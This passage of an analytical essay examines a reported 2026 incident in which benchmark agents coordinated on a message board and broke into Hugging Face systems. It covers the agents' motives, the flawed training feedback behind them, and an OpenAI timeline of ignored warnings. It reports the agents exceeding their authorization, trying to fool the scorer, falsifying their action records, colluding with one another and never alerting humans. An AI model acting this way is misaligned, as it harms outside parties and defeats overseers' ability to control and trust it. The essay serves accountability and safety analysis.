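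The first explanations resembled Anthropic's. Fortune (2026) suggested in late July that the models may not have considered their actions "cheating". If so, they misunderstood the rules, and stating them clearly might have stopped the models.

A month later, investigators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, published findings that contradict this. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged. Roughly 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. In the sample of transcripts the investigators checked for this, agents often acknowledged going beyond their task. One noted that the user "only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another wrote that the attack was out of scope,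 but that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part.

A few agents held back. One called the activity malicious and decided to stay out of it. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it considered this social engineering. But such doubts rarely changed what agents did, and the investigators found no agent that tried to alert a human.

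### A false belief that doesn't help

The agents did have one important false belief. Within hours of setting up the message board, they found a way to produce the correct answer to any of their tasks without solving it. They didn't rely on this method because they thought the automatic scorer would read the record of their actions and disqualify them. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI's scorer didn't check this record.

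The agents therefore wanted to find out how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, and this seems to have been the main motive for the attack. The investigators had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The classifiers found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. The primary motive was to understand or reach the scorer for about 60 agents and to find solutions or records for about 30, though the two often overlapped. In its technical report, released the same day, OpenAI describes the agents more simply as looking for solutions online.

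Knowing the truth about the scorer would only have made it easier for the agents to cheat. They could have handed in their answers and would have had little reason to attack anyone, so by a crude version of the counterfactual test, the attack resulted from a false belief. But a burglar who breaks a window because he doesn't know that the door is unlocked also has a false belief, and he still intends to steal.

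The test should therefore be whether knowing the facts would have led the system to do what its designers wanted. The relevant fact here is that Hugging Face was off limits, and many of the agents evidently knew that already.

Anthropic's retraction is a reason not to trust what models write about their beliefs, and this evidence also comes mostly from written reasoning. But a model can justify continuing by writing that its target is simulated, while an agent that writes that its target is out of bounds and attacks anyway gains no such justification. The agents also worked hard to falsify the record of their actions but showed no interest in altering their reasoning, apparently because they thought the scorer wouldn't read that reasoning.

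The investigation's limits are a better reason for caution. Wijk and colleagues had six days on site and delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They couldn't rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI had also blocked access to the research model, which drove most of the attack, so they couldn't rerun it with different information.

### What the training had rewarded

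Even so, the evidence clearly favors a wrong goal over confusion or an innocent mistake. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the models' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The models also seem to have been capable of behaving better. In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI gave models the instructions and supporting software it uses in its products, and their tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. Shah and colleagues count rewording a model's instructions as a way to tune it, so by their standard these models were capable of staying within bounds.

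It is less clear that this was goal misgeneralization, which requires correct training feedback, because OpenAI found that some of the feedback had been wrong. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing it, but it got access to the original, copied it, and earned a reward. Such cheating and the probing of out-of-bounds systems both became more common over the training runs behind the research model. To that extent, the attack grew out of specification gaming.

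The cooperation between agents, by contrast, looks like goal misgeneralization. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and it believes that they generalized this to channels they improvised, although training later reinforced the use of those channels too. Some agents even took part in experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing in order to get information for the others, which a system seeking only a high score for itself wouldn't do.

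### Two months of warnings

OpenAI's best defense is that the agents used flaws in outside software that nobody knew about. As with the rat in the gasoline case, however, a developer can be responsible for an accident of a foreseeable kind even if the details were a surprise. OpenAI had seen this kind of behavior well before July 8, as its own timeline shows:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
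| May 12 | An agent in training left a message asking other agents for a file |
| About May 26 | Agents got internet access they weren't supposed to have, and an internal team noticed such behavior |
| June 27 | A monitoring alert led staff to a test in which agents were misusing a shared service, and they advised that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | Staff found that agents had taken control of that service, and shut it down |
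| July 7 | Cybersecurity tests resumed on a repaired version |
| July 8 | Agents reached the internet again |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner. It adds that its incident-response leaders hadn't understood the significance of the message board. Other people at OpenAI had already seen the messages. The leaders' ignorance is like that of John at the fitness center, who didn't know what the button did because he had thrown away the booklet.

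OpenAI wasn't indifferent. It made repairs before restarting the tests, and the agents then got out through a different flaw. But it restarted two days after discovering a serious break-in, with its usual safeguards off, and didn't connect its agents to the attack on Hugging Face until July 20, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. OpenAI says its present monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

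The impossible tasks in ExploitGym are more excusable. They were included unintentionally, and ExploitGym had openly estimated that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs might be impossible to exploit in the required way. Anyone who ran the benchmark could have known that many agents would have no honest way to pass. Agents with impossible tasks were the most likely to look for ways to cheat, and OpenAI found that 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board were among the 198, out of 898, that no model had solved.
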